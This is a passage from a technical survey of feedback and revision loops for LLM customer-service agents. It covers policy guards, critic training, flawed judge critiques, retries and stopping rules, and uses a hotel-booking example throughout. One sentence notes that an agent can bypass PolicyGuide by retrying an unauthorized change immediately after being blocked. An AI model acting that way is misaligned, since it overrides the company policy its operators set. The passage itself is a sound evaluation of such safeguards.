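Kang and colleagues also checked whether the agent followed the required order of steps in these tasks, using criteria that two of them first drafted separately. Without checks, 17.5% of runs both succeeded and followed the procedure, compared with 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Verification at every customer turn costs about $0.40 per conversation. PolicyGuide also blocks only the first unauthorized change after each customer message, so an agent that ignores the advice and immediately tries again can still make the change.

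The telecom gain may not extend to stronger agents. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their tests because the best system on the τ²-bench leaderboard already passed more than 98% of the tasks.

A check on actions also misses promises made in replies. If an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never issues one, PolicyGuard has no action to block. NOMOS doesn't cover rules about what an agent may say either. A company that has to honor such promises, or handle complaints about broken ones, needs to check the draft reply as well. This check could compare any commitment in the draft with the policy and the actions the agent has completed.

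## Turning a low score into feedback text

When a draft fails a check, the generator needs some indication of what to change. The feedback text can be as brief as "try again" or as long as a rewritten reply. In LLM-Augmenter's tests, a fixed sentence did as well as a detailed critique, but the score could easily miss what the detail added. More recent studies find that specific feedback helps more if it is right, but often it isn't, because a judge can score a reply correctly and still give a false or trivial reason.

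### Five levels of detail

Suppose a guest with a dog asks what a double room costs for Friday and Saturday nights. The hotel's records list $140 a night for the room and $15 a night for each dog, so the total is $310. The draft reply is "A double room for both nights is $280 in total, and dogs stay free."

| Level | Feedback text | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Your reply doesn't match the hotel's records." | A score and a threshold |
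| Place of the error | "The problem is 'dogs stay free'." | A check on each claim |
| Reason | "'Dogs stay free' is wrong because the hotel charges for dogs." | A comparison of the claim with the records |
| Missing fact | "'Dogs stay free' is wrong because the hotel charges $15 a night for each dog." | The relevant record |
| Proposed fix | "Replace the reply with 'A double room for both nights is $310 in total, including $30 for your dog.'" | The correct answer |

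If the feedback gives only the verdict, the generator has to find the error itself and might change the room rate, which was right. If the feedback gives the missing fact, the generator still has to update the total. If the feedback proposes a fix, the generator has almost nothing left to do, but the evaluator has written the reply, and any mistake in it may go straight to the guest. The system should therefore score the new draft like any other.

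A system can also supply missing facts without writing feedback. In *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*, Jang, Son and colleagues (2024) built a small model that rewrites any reply whose faithfulness score falls below a threshold. They trained it jointly to tag names in the evidence and to write a faithful reply, so that learning to tag would help it use the right names. The rewritten replies contained more of the expected names, but their wording was less varied. The tags cover people, places, organisations and a miscellaneous class, so the method is better suited to correcting the name of a landmark than to adding an omitted $15 charge.

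### Templates, trained generators and prompted critics

The simplest way to produce feedback text is a fixed template. LLM-Augmenter's message for any low KF1 score was "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." KF1 is a single number for the whole reply, so it doesn't show where the error is. The template also gives the same reason for every low score. That reason only loosely fitted the apology in the Nirala exchange, because the apology hadn't contradicted the reviews.

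A more specific check allows a more specific template, as with the program that compares a quoted room price with the database. The message is as reliable as the check and the database, but a programmer has to anticipate each kind of error.

A trained text generator can respond to errors that nobody anticipated, and LLM-Augmenter's feedback function, *Q*, can be such a generator. In Microsoft's example, the question about a Los Angeles Galaxy transfer asks for a player who came from a team with 12 international titles. The draft names Jaime Penedo and repeats the detail about the titles. The feedback confirms that Penedo came from C.S.D. Municipal but notes that there is no information about the team's number of titles, which shows both where the error is and why it is an error. Training a model to write such messages requires examples of good feedback or some other way to tell good feedback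 from bad.

The third option is to prompt a language model to criticise the draft. This needs no training and works on almost any task, but it adds a model call, and the criticism may report a fault that isn't there or miss a real one. If the same model writes both the draft and the criticism, it may well overlook the dog charge in both.

### LLM-Augmenter's comparison

Microsoft compared the template with ChatGPT's criticism of its own drafts on customer-service questions, using evidence from keyword search.

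| Feedback | KF1 |
|---|---|
| None | 34.07% |
| Template | 37.41% |
| ChatGPT's own criticism | 37.10% |

Both kinds of feedback raised KF1 by about three points, and the difference between them is too small to show that the template is better. Microsoft noted that ChatGPT's suggestions were more detailed and guessed that they would help more on complex tasks.

When the system prompted ChatGPT twice without feedback and kept the draft with the higher KF1, the score rose only slightly, so a second try alone doesn't explain the template's gain. Even feedback that only points out an inconsistency seems to direct the model back to the evidence.

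That may be one reason why adding detail to the feedback didn't help. If the usual fault was ignoring the reviews, as in the Nirala exchange, a reminder to use them was enough. ChatGPT in early 2023 may also have been bad at critiquing replies.

Alternatively, the critiques may have improved the replies in ways that KF1 doesn't measure. Suppose the evidence is "Dogs cost $15 per night. Parking costs $10 per night." The draft "Dogs cost $10 per night" has the wrong price, but all five of its words occur in the ten words of evidence, so its KF1 is 2 × 5/(5 + 10), or 0.67. If a good critique explained that $10 is the parking charge, the corrected reply, "Dogs cost $15 per night", would also score 0.67. Human raters might have noticed such corrections, but Microsoft's raters compared LLM-Augmenter with plain ChatGPT, not one kind of feedback with the other.

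Specific feedback had a clear advantage in a newer experiment on writing tasks. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model revise the same drafts with different feedback. An automated evaluator gave the drafts an average score of 72.33.

| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None, only an instruction to revise | 0.97 |
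| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique written for a different draft | 0.55 |
| An untrained 120-billion-parameter model's critique of the draft | 1.49 |
| A trained critic's critique of the draft | 2.78 |

A *critic* is a model that writes feedback text about a draft. The generic critique was hardly better than none, and the mismatched one was worse, so the trained critic's advantage came from its comments on each particular draft. But the much larger untrained critic gained only about half a point over no critique, which suggests that criticising the right draft isn't enough. Microsoft's ChatGPT critic was also untrained. None of these tasks was a dialogue, where drafts are shorter and a single wrong fact can matter more than overall writing quality.

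### Right score, wrong reason

Suppose an LLM judge correctly gives the hotel draft a low score but criticizes it only for omitting the check-in time. The generator adds the check-in time and still wrongly tells the guest that dogs stay free. If the critique instead claimed that the room rate was wrong, the generator would change the one correct figure. A designer who tests only the judge's scores would miss both problems.

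*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a judge picks the better of two replies for a bad reason. The judges read both replies, write a critique and choose one. With only two choices, a judge can easily be right even when its critique is wrong. In one example, a judge compared two accounts of the French Revolution, declared both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human reviewer also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Someone revising the second account with the judge's critique would reorganise it and leave the errors in.

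The team compared each judge's main points with those in a human critique of the same pair and counted the judge's critique as flawed if the two sets of points overlapped too little. When the judge chose correctly, its critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a judge. On mathematics problems, where a lucky guess is much less likely, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning.

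These percentages may be too high, because a critique can make a sound point that the human reviewer didn't mention. They also don't separate false critiques from vague or trivial ones, though all three are poor guides to revision. Newer models than these judges now exist, but a judge still has an incentive to guess if developers train it only on its choices.

A live system has no human critique for comparison, and asking another model to check a critique without one is much less reliable. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 73% correctly when it assessed them directly and 92% when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. The sample is small, but the gap is large for both models.

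A hotel can check some of the facts in a critique before passing it on. If the critique gives the dog charge as $15, a program can look up the charge. A program can't look up whether a reply is "unhelpful" or "unclear", so a critic is easier to supervise if it must cite a record for each complaint.

### Rewarding better revisions

An obvious way to train a critic is to reward it when its feedback leads to a better reply. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tried this on school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. The critic judged an answer and wrote feedback, and a second model revised the answer.

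They tried three rewards for the critic. The first rewarded a correct revision, and the second rewarded the change in correctness from draft to revision. Both made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but corrected few wrong ones. The third gave 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive. It corrected more wrong answers but also led the second model to spoil right ones. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right or wrong answers and worse at recognising the other.

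Both faults would harm a dialogue system, because a cautious critic would fail to flag "dogs stay free" and an aggressive one would criticize a correct room rate.

Xi and colleagues solved this by training the verdict first. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if it correctly judges whether the answer is right and 0 otherwise. In the second, its reward is

*r* = *r*(revision) + β*r*(verdict)

where each *r* on the right is 1 for a correct revision or verdict and 0 otherwise, and β sets the weight on the verdict. A further penalty discourages the critic from drifting too far from its first-stage behavior. With the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the method improved performance by 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others. A hotel could use the same rewards if it had a set of test conversations with known correct bookings.

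Writing tasks have no answer key, and the quality of a revision doesn't reliably show whether the critique was good, because a strong generator may improve a draft without following the feedback and a weak one may fail to carry out good advice. Kim and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge read the task, draft, critique and revision. The judge assesses whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the revision still fits the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is used as the critic's reward. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, the generator revises the draft with each one, and training makes the higher-scoring critiques more likely.

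The critic trained this way produced the gain of 2.78 points in the comparison above. A critic rewarded only for better revisions gained 2.11, and one rewarded only for critiques that looked good to a judge gained 1.90. When the team replaced small untrained critics with larger ones, the judge rated the critiques higher but the revisions barely improved, so a judge's rating is evidently poor evidence that a critique is useful.

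The critic also worked best with the generator it had trained with. In a separate test, the team used critics to produce revisions, then trained the 8-billion-parameter generator to prefer these to its first drafts. The generator's score rose by 3.63 points with a critic tailored to it, 2.75 with one tailored to a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.29 with one tailored to a 3-billion-parameter model. A business that replaces its generator may therefore need to retrain its critic.

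### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Wang and colleagues instead reward a judge for giving the reasons that people give. A wrong choice earns 0, while a correct one earns 1, plus a bonus if an LLM finds that the critique's main points sufficiently match a human critique's. Only correct choices can earn the bonus because the team found that incorrect choices almost always came with flawed critiques.

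Human critiques are expensive, so the team trained another model to predict the bonus for examples that lacked one. They had to keep updating this model during training because it became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

The bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on one set of human preferences from 71.3% to 73.8%. It also made the critiques more specific. The judge used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a judge trained without the bonus, and more often used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated". The judge trained without it more often used general praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear", which doesn't identify anything for a generator to fix.

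Critiques from the judge trained with the bonus were also more useful for revision. The team selected two answers to each problem and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a new one, guided only by a judge's critiques. On a programming test, 87.2% of the new answers were correct with this judge's critiques, compared with 82.3% with the other judge's. On mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

A single similarity score doesn't show the judge which point it missed. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human critiques to train a model that writes a short rubric for each pair of replies, with one to five points that a good critique should make. For the hotel draft, one point might be that the reply wrongly promises a free stay for the dog. A second model labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. A vague or partial mention counts as missing, so a critique that only calls the reply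 "not fully accurate" earns no credit for the point about the dog.

If *m* points are matched, *u* are missing and *e* are incorrect, the critique's score is

*q* = 2*m*/(2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

Suppose the rubric has four points. A critique that makes two correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/(4 + 1 + 2) = 0.57. A critique that makes two correctly and omits the other two scores 4/(4 + 2) = 0.67. Getting a point wrong therefore lowers the score more than omitting it, which is sensible when a generator may act on the false criticism.

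As in the method of Wang and colleagues, this score adds to the reward only if the judge chooses the better reply. The rubric also helps when every attempt at an example fails. The judge then tries again and is given the labels for one of its critiques, but not the right choice. Li and colleagues trained the judge on 60,000 pairs of replies, only 12,000 of which had human critiques. Once trained, the judge works without the rubric models.

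A 12-billion-parameter judge trained with a rubric score in its reward gave unreliable critiques for 17.1% of its correct choices, compared with 25.8% without the rubric score. Including the score also raised another measure of agreement with human critiques from 15.0 to 19.4 out of 100, so even the better critiques had little in common with the human ones by that measure. The apparent rate of bad critiques depends heavily on how closely they have to match a person's.

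Both methods train judges to compare two replies, but a revision loop often has only one draft. A designer could adapt the training to single replies, or have the generator write two drafts and revise the better one, which requires another model call.

### Scoring, explaining and rewriting under one rubric

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for single answers. One model reads the question and answer and writes a rubric for that answer, averaging about eight items, each with its own 0-to-5 scale. A second model takes one item at a time and writes a score, the reason for it, a suggested edit (such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion) and a revised answer. For the hotel draft, an item might be whether the total includes every charge that applies to this guest.

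Human raters gave these rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.33 for a fixed checklist. The difference in coverage was smaller, 4.24 against 4.03.

The team also trained versions of the second model that left out parts of this sequence.

| What the model writes | Answers improved |
|---|---|
| Score, reason, suggestion and revised answer | 73.5% |
| The same without the reason | 60.5% |
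| The same without the suggestion | 61.6% |
| Revised answer only | 62.4% |

Feedback that gave only a reason or only a suggestion was no better than rewriting the answer directly, but giving both added 11 percentage points. In the hotel example, this would favor feedback that explains why "dogs stay free" is wrong and gives the new wording and total.

Training the critic had a smaller effect than these differences suggest. A trained 7-billion-parameter critic improved 73.2% of answers and made 6.7% worse, compared with 69.5% and 10.8% for the same model before training. An untrained 14-billion-parameter model improved 73.8%.

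GPT-5 wrote the training examples and judged the revisions, so it may have favored answers that resembled its own. It judged each revision only on the rubric item that had prompted the change, so a revision that corrected the hotel's total but dropped the guest's dates could count as an improvement. A live system would also have to combine about eight revisions into one reply, or choose which rubric item to act on.

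Du and colleagues kept a training example only if two other models gave the same score as GPT-5. This filter removes doubtful scores, but three models can all give an answer 2 out of 5 even when the written reason for that score is wrong. All the examples were reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics, where a critic can often find the error by working through the answer. To find the dog charge, a critic has to check the hotel's records instead.

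## Whether revision improves the reply, and when to stop

Revision works best when the feedback identifies something the generator missed, such as which fact is wrong. Models usually improve a reply only a little when they have to find their own mistakes, and small models often do better by starting over. Most of the gain comes in the first few rounds. After that, the system has to send the draft, pick another one or hand the conversation to a person.

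### LLM-Augmenter's gains in 2023

Microsoft tested feedback on the customer-service questions and on 1,370 examples of news chat from Reddit. The team ran ChatGPT with and without feedback, using either evidence the system had retrieved or ideal evidence (the passages marked as correct in the data). Each cell below gives the result without feedback, then with it.

| Test | KF1 (%) | BLEURT (%) | Average reply length |
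|---|---|---|---|
| News chat, retrieved evidence | 34.96 → 36.41 | 26.89 → 27.71 | 47 → 54 |
| News chat, ideal evidence | 57.44 → 60.76 | 40.55 → 42.15 | 44 → 47 |
| Customer service, retrieved evidence | 34.07 → 37.41 | 47.21 → 44.71 | 33 → 45 |
| Customer service, ideal evidence | 45.63 → 52.83 | 54.38 → 52.49 | 33 → 45 |

KF1 rose in all four tests, but the system asked for a redraft when KF1 was low, and KF1 was also Microsoft's main measure of whether the redrafts were better.

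The customer service results are less favorable on measures that compare a reply with a person's reply. With both kinds of evidence, scores fell on BLEURT, a trained model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, and on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. The BLEU score dropped from 4.78 to 3.86 with retrieved evidence.

Replies also grew from 33 to 45 words, and added length alone can raise KF1. If every word of a reply comes from 100 words of evidence, its KF1 is 0.50 at 33 words and 0.62 at 45.

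These figures don't show that feedback made the replies worse. A reply can differ from a person's and still be good, and METEOR, which also compares replies with human ones, rose from 13.61 to 14.74. On news chat with retrieved evidence, BLEU and BLEURT both rose. Human ratings are better evidence of whether feedback helped, and Microsoft's raters preferred LLM-Augmenter to plain ChatGPT. But plain ChatGPT had neither feedback nor retrieved evidence, so the ratings can't separate the effects of the two.

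In Microsoft's Wikipedia test, the final score was more independent of the utility function. The utility function measured how much of the evidence a reply contained, while the final F1 score compared the reply with the correct answer. Feedback raised F1 from 8.08% to 11.80%. Recall more than doubled, from 14.77% to 33.87%, but precision rose only from 7.06% to 8.93%. ChatGPT's replies therefore contained the answer more often, but still included many other words.

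### Feedback or a second try

A redraft can be better than the first draft by luck. To test whether feedback helps, researchers have to compare a redraft written with feedback to another attempt written without it.

Microsoft compared revising with feedback to drafting twice without it. Feedback raised KF1 by much more, and the comparison was fair on that measure because both methods used KF1 to decide what to send. Giving feedback on every draft also helped, but it took more calls to ChatGPT and worked less well than giving feedback only on low-scoring drafts.

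Newer experiments with small models had the opposite result. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave models 378 short programming tasks and up to eight retries on each. In the first condition, the model received only the original task again. In the second, it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong. In the third, it received the failed program and the test results, including the failing input and the expected output. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

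| Model size | No retry | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% |

Test results appear to raise the smallest model's score by 12.2 percentage points compared with no retry, but they lower it by 6.1 points compared with fresh attempts.

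Verma attributes the loss to *anchoring*, in which a model with its failed program in the prompt makes small edits instead of trying another approach. Between 33% and 68% of these retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Across six model configurations, the loss was smaller when the model's first attempts were better. By 7 billion parameters, the difference between fresh attempts and retries with feedback was too small to distinguish from chance.

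Larger models make better use of error messages. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to four repairs per program. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on one set of tasks and 16.0 to 30.0 on another. These gains include the benefit of trying again, but when Arimbur compared repair with independent attempts, repair became more worthwhile as models became more capable.

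The kind of error mattered too. Models repaired about 77% of errors that involved an undefined name, but only about 45% of those in which the program ran and gave a wrong result. An error message that identifies an undefined name points almost directly to the fix, whereas the model still has to work out the cause of a wrong result.

Fresh attempts help most when failures are random. If a model sometimes makes a mistake adding the room charge and the dog charge, another draft may well get the total right. But if it consistently fails to use the reviews in its prompt, as ChatGPT may often have done in Microsoft's test, it will probably fail again unless the prompt changes. This could explain why a simple reminder to use the evidence worked better than a second draft in Microsoft's test, while detailed test results worked no better than fresh attempts in Verma's.

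### Near-perfect feedback

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would correct every error if feedback were always right, using nine tasks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. A solver model answered each question. If the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution, and wrote feedback. A filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver then tried again, with all its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

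Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. It stayed below the target, the accuracy the solver would have reached by using all the valid feedback. After ten rounds, the best models were still 15% to 25% short on AIME, a mathematics competition, and 3% to 8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Jiang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the errors left by two versions of Claude 3.7 on four of the tasks. Between 62.8% and 100% of the errors came from what they call feedback resistance, where Claude didn't apply clear and accurate feedback. Most of the others came from faulty feedback. The classifier agreed with human annotators on 96% of a sample. The 100% figures come from small sets, since AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

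The quality of the feedback still made a large difference. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA the difference was 10.6 points.

The team also tried to stop the solver from repeating wrong answers. They had it generate 25 answers, discarded any that had already failed, and picked one of the rest at random. This helped, but accuracy remained below the target. The cause is unclear. Models that were more confident in their first answers were no less likely to correct them, and neither the familiarity of the topic nor the number of reasoning steps explained the failures.

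Revision would be harder to get right in a live dialogue system than it was for these solvers. The experiment stopped revising an answer once it was correct, so revision could not spoil it. A hotel's evaluator doesn't have the correct reply to compare against, so it will sometimes send back a good one for revision.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

Revising a reply means finding what is wrong and correcting it. *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separates these two steps using 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist, averaging about ten yes-or-no items. A reply passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets every item.

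In *self-refinement*, the model could revise its answer over five turns without feedback. In *guided refinement*, it received the checklist items that its last answer had failed. The table shows the share of replies that passed.

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
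| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |

None of the 34 models gained more than 2.6 points through self-refinement, and many got slightly worse. Between its second and third turns, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, changed 19.1% of its responses from correct to incorrect and 8.1% from incorrect to correct.

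The models' main difficulty was finding the faults in their replies. When Lee and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full checklist without marking which items it had failed, its fifth-turn score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. In another test, models could receive feedback on only half of the checklist items. They corrected most of the faults in that half but few of the others.

A hotel can put requirements such as "include every charge in the total" in the prompt, so that the generator can check its own draft against them. The hotel's feedback should also list every fault in one message. If it mentions only the dog charge, the redraft will probably fix that and still omit the check-in time.

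The gains from guided refinement are partly circular, like those in KF1, because the model received items from the same checklist that GPT-4.1 used to grade it. Experts judged 96.1% of a sample of checklist items appropriate, but a revision could satisfy all ten items and still add a false statement that none of them covers. Lee and colleagues also wrote most checklists using reference answers, so an item may reveal part of the solution. A live system can write items for its general requirements but not for facts it doesn't have.

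### Feedback from users

Users often notice faults that an evaluator misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) collected complaints and corrections from real chatbot conversations. It excluded feedback that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised the replies with and without the user's feedback. Both versions are revisions, so the difference between them comes from the feedback.

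The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in good replies to difficult questions, mostly about mathematics and code. It swapped a name, reversed a condition, removed a crucial detail or switched cause and effect, then wrote feedback explaining how to fix each error. The table gives the share of issues resolved.

| Replies | Gemini 3 Flash, no feedback | Gemini 3 Flash, feedback | Qwen3-8B, no feedback | Qwen3-8B, feedback |
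|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real conversations | 70% | 89% | 26% | 53% |
| With planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 42.7% | 77.9% |

A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had resolved the issue. Its judgments agreed well with human checks on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so the exact figures for the real conversations are uncertain. The results on planted errors are better evidence that feedback helps, and even just stating that the reply was wrong raised the resolution rate by 3.4 points for the large model and 10.3 for the small one.

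The user can give this kind of feedback only after seeing a reply, so the system can't use it until the next turn. If a guest writes, "But I have a dog", the system can treat the message as a correction and check the pet charges before drafting another reply.

### A loop with 1,000 drafts

Even good feedback helps only if the evaluator sends back the drafts that need revision. Suppose a system writes 1,000 drafts and 200 are bad. Its evaluator catches 80% of the bad drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

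| | Sent back | Sent to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bad drafts | 160 | 40 |
| 800 good drafts | 80 | 720 |
| Total | 240 | 760 |

The system redrafts the 240 replies and sends the new versions unchecked. If 20% of the redrafts are bad, 48 bad replies go out in addition to the 40 that the evaluator missed, for a total of 88. If 50% are bad, 120 go out in addition to the 40, for a total of 160. Without the loop, all 200 bad drafts would have gone out.

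If *q* is the share of redrafts that are bad, the number of bad replies sent is

40 + 240*q*

The loop leaves the number of errors unchanged when this equals 200, which gives *q* = 2/3. That is also the share of bad drafts among those sent back (160 out of 240), so redrafting reduces errors only if the new versions are bad less often than the ones they replace.

If first drafts failed at random, redrafts would also fail 20% of the time. The true rate will often be higher, because the evaluator mostly sends back replies to difficult questions. For example, redrafting can't supply a pet charge that the database doesn't list. If the 50% failure rate also applies when the loop redrafts the 80 good replies, 40 of them will become bad.

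Checking the redrafts catches many of these errors. At the 50% rate, an evaluator with the same accuracy would catch 96 of the 120 bad redrafts and wrongly flag 12 of the 120 good ones. Handing those 108 conversations to staff would cut the number of bad replies that reach users from 160 to 64. This assumes that the evaluator is as accurate on redrafts as on first drafts. It may be less accurate, because the feedback has steered the redrafts toward whatever the evaluator rewards.

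### Send, retry or hand over

The best decision depends on the cost of each mistake as well as its probability. Let *p* be the probability that the current draft is bad, and *q* the probability that a redraft would be. Let *L* be the cost of sending a bad reply, *d* the cost of redrafting, including the user's extra wait, and *h* the cost of handing the conversation to a person who will get it right. The expected costs are

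send: *pL*

redraft once and send: *d* + *qL*

hand over: *h*

Redrafting is better than sending when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *d*. The improvement has to be worth more than the delay.

Suppose a bad reply costs the hotel $20, a redraft costs 10 cents and a handover costs $6. In the example above, a draft that passed the check has a 5.3% chance (40/760) of being bad, and one that failed has a 67% chance.

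| Draft | Send | Redraft, 20% bad | Redraft, 50% bad | Hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | $1.05 | $4.10 | $10.10 | $6.00 |
| Failed the check | $13.33 | $4.10 | $10.10 | $6.00 |

The hotel should send the drafts that pass. For those that fail, it should redraft if 20% of redrafts are bad and hand over if 50% are. To estimate these rates, it needs people to label a sample of first drafts and redrafts.

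The same considerations can guide the choice of threshold. A stricter threshold catches more bad drafts but also sends back more good ones, which adds delay and risks making them worse. A hotel may want a strict threshold for replies about payments and a looser one for replies about the view from a room.

An agent must also judge when to hand a customer over to a person. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an agent that questions customers and routes their cases. More than 90% of its handovers were needed (precision), and it made more than 90% of the handovers that were needed (recall). At 90% recall, one in ten customers who need a person would be left with the agent. A simple rule, such as handing over whenever a required fact is missing after a second search, can cover some of these cases.

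### Picking another draft

A system can also write several drafts of every reply and choose among them. This takes more computation than redrafting only when a draft fails. Two drafts for each of 1,000 replies take 2,000 calls to the generator, while the loop above takes 1,240. But if the drafts run in parallel, the user waits little longer than for one, whereas in the loop 240 users wait for a second draft.

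A small model may choose poorly among its own solutions. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) had small models write eight solutions to each of 300 mathematics problems, then compared letting the model pick the best solution with taking the most common answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, taking the most common answer was more accurate by 8.0 points on one set of problems and 11.3 on the other. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the differences were only 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

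The same study compared revision with counting when both generated the same amount of text. With 7-billion-parameter models, repeatedly criticizing and rewriting an answer was 3.6 points less accurate than counting on the easier set and 6.3 points less accurate on the harder one. The models received no outside information, such as the correct answer, so these results don't apply to feedback from a hotel's database.

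A program can count how many drafts state the same fact, but not how many give the same reply, because two good replies rarely use the same words. If seven of eight drafts quote a total of $310 and one quotes $280, the system can discard the $280 draft. Counting won't catch an error that every draft makes, such as omitting the dog charge.

Judges can also fail to recognise a successful correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined pairs of revisions in which only the one written with feedback had fixed the issue. On planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the corrected reply in 54.6% of cases when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions and in 80.9% when Qwen3-8B had. In the rest, it preferred the uncorrected reply or called a tie. The researchers found signs that improvements in style influenced its choices.

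A system that keeps whichever draft a judge prefers may throw away the correction. When the feedback identifies a particular fault, the system should check whether the new draft fixes it before comparing the drafts on other qualities.

### When to stop

The simplest way to end a loop is to set a fixed limit on the number of rounds. Arimbur found that two repairs achieved 76% to 95% of the gain from four. Verma found that two retries achieved about half of the gain from eight, and that by the seventh, further retries had almost no effect. With Lee and colleagues' guided refinement, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 81.7% after one round and by another 16.7 percentage points over the next three.

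These results support a limit of one or two retries for most live conversations. More may be worthwhile when a program can check the result exactly and the user can wait, as with a complicated booking. Otherwise, each round adds delay and may make a good reply worse, and over many rounds the scores can become a less accurate measure of quality.

Letting the model decide when to stop revising is risky. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which a model judges its own answer and tries again if it judges the answer wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model judged its answers right on all 300 problems, so it never retried. Its answers were right on 74% of the easier problems and 46% of the harder ones. *ATLAS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a loop that ends when the feedback model approves an answer. That model often approved the first draft, so the loop ended after one check on most questions.

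Developers can detect when an evaluator is missing bad drafts by recording how often the system sends drafts back for revision. If people find that 20% of first drafts are bad but the system sends back only 1%, the evaluator is missing most of the bad ones. Average reply scores wouldn't reveal this if they came from the same evaluator.

Checking takes time as well. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1's grading took an average of 22.9 seconds and cost 2.8 cents per problem in guided refinement, compared with 51.1 seconds and 3.8 cents in self-refinement. These totals cover several turns of long answers, so grading a hotel reply would take less time. A system with a time limit still has to count the evaluator's time along with the generator's, and it should skip a redraft that can't finish before the limit.

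### Learning what to do next

LLM-Augmenter's policy can also learn these decisions. Microsoft proposed training it in three stages. It would start from rules written by experts, such as always searching the product database when a customer names a product. It would then practise with a language model playing the user, and finally learn from real users.

In Microsoft's experiment, REINFORCE adjusted the policy's parameters θ to maximise the expected reward,

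max over θ of E[*R*(*s*, *a*)]

where *s* is the state in working memory, *a* is the policy's action and the reward *R* is KF1. After about 600 interactions, the trained policy passed one that chose its actions at random. It eventually reached a KF1 of about 37.5%.

This shows the policy could learn from the score, but a random policy is easy to beat. Microsoft's handwritten policy reached 37.41% on customer service, although it used ChatGPT, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

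Microsoft also compared three fixed rules for fetching evidence. Always fetching it gave the highest KF1 but required the most searches. Using ChatGPT to decide was better than never fetching evidence, but ChatGPT triggered a search in only 24% of cases. Microsoft concluded that a policy should be trained to predict when a search is needed.

The reward in the experiment gave the policy little reason to learn this. It didn't charge for searches, calls to the model or the user's time, so an extra search was worthwhile if it raised KF1 at all. A designer who wants the policy to learn when to stop could subtract these costs:

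*R* = quality − *c* × (number of calls)

Here *c* is the gain in quality that would justify one more call. The policy would still learn to stop at the wrong time if the quality score were wrong, as KF1 often is.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Designers usually choose a threshold by trying several on test conversations. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. The method removes doubtful claims from a reply rather than asking for a new reply.

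The method needs an evaluator that gives higher scores to claims that are more likely to be true. The designer also chooses α, the largest acceptable probability that a reply will contain a false claim. The threshold is then set as follows.

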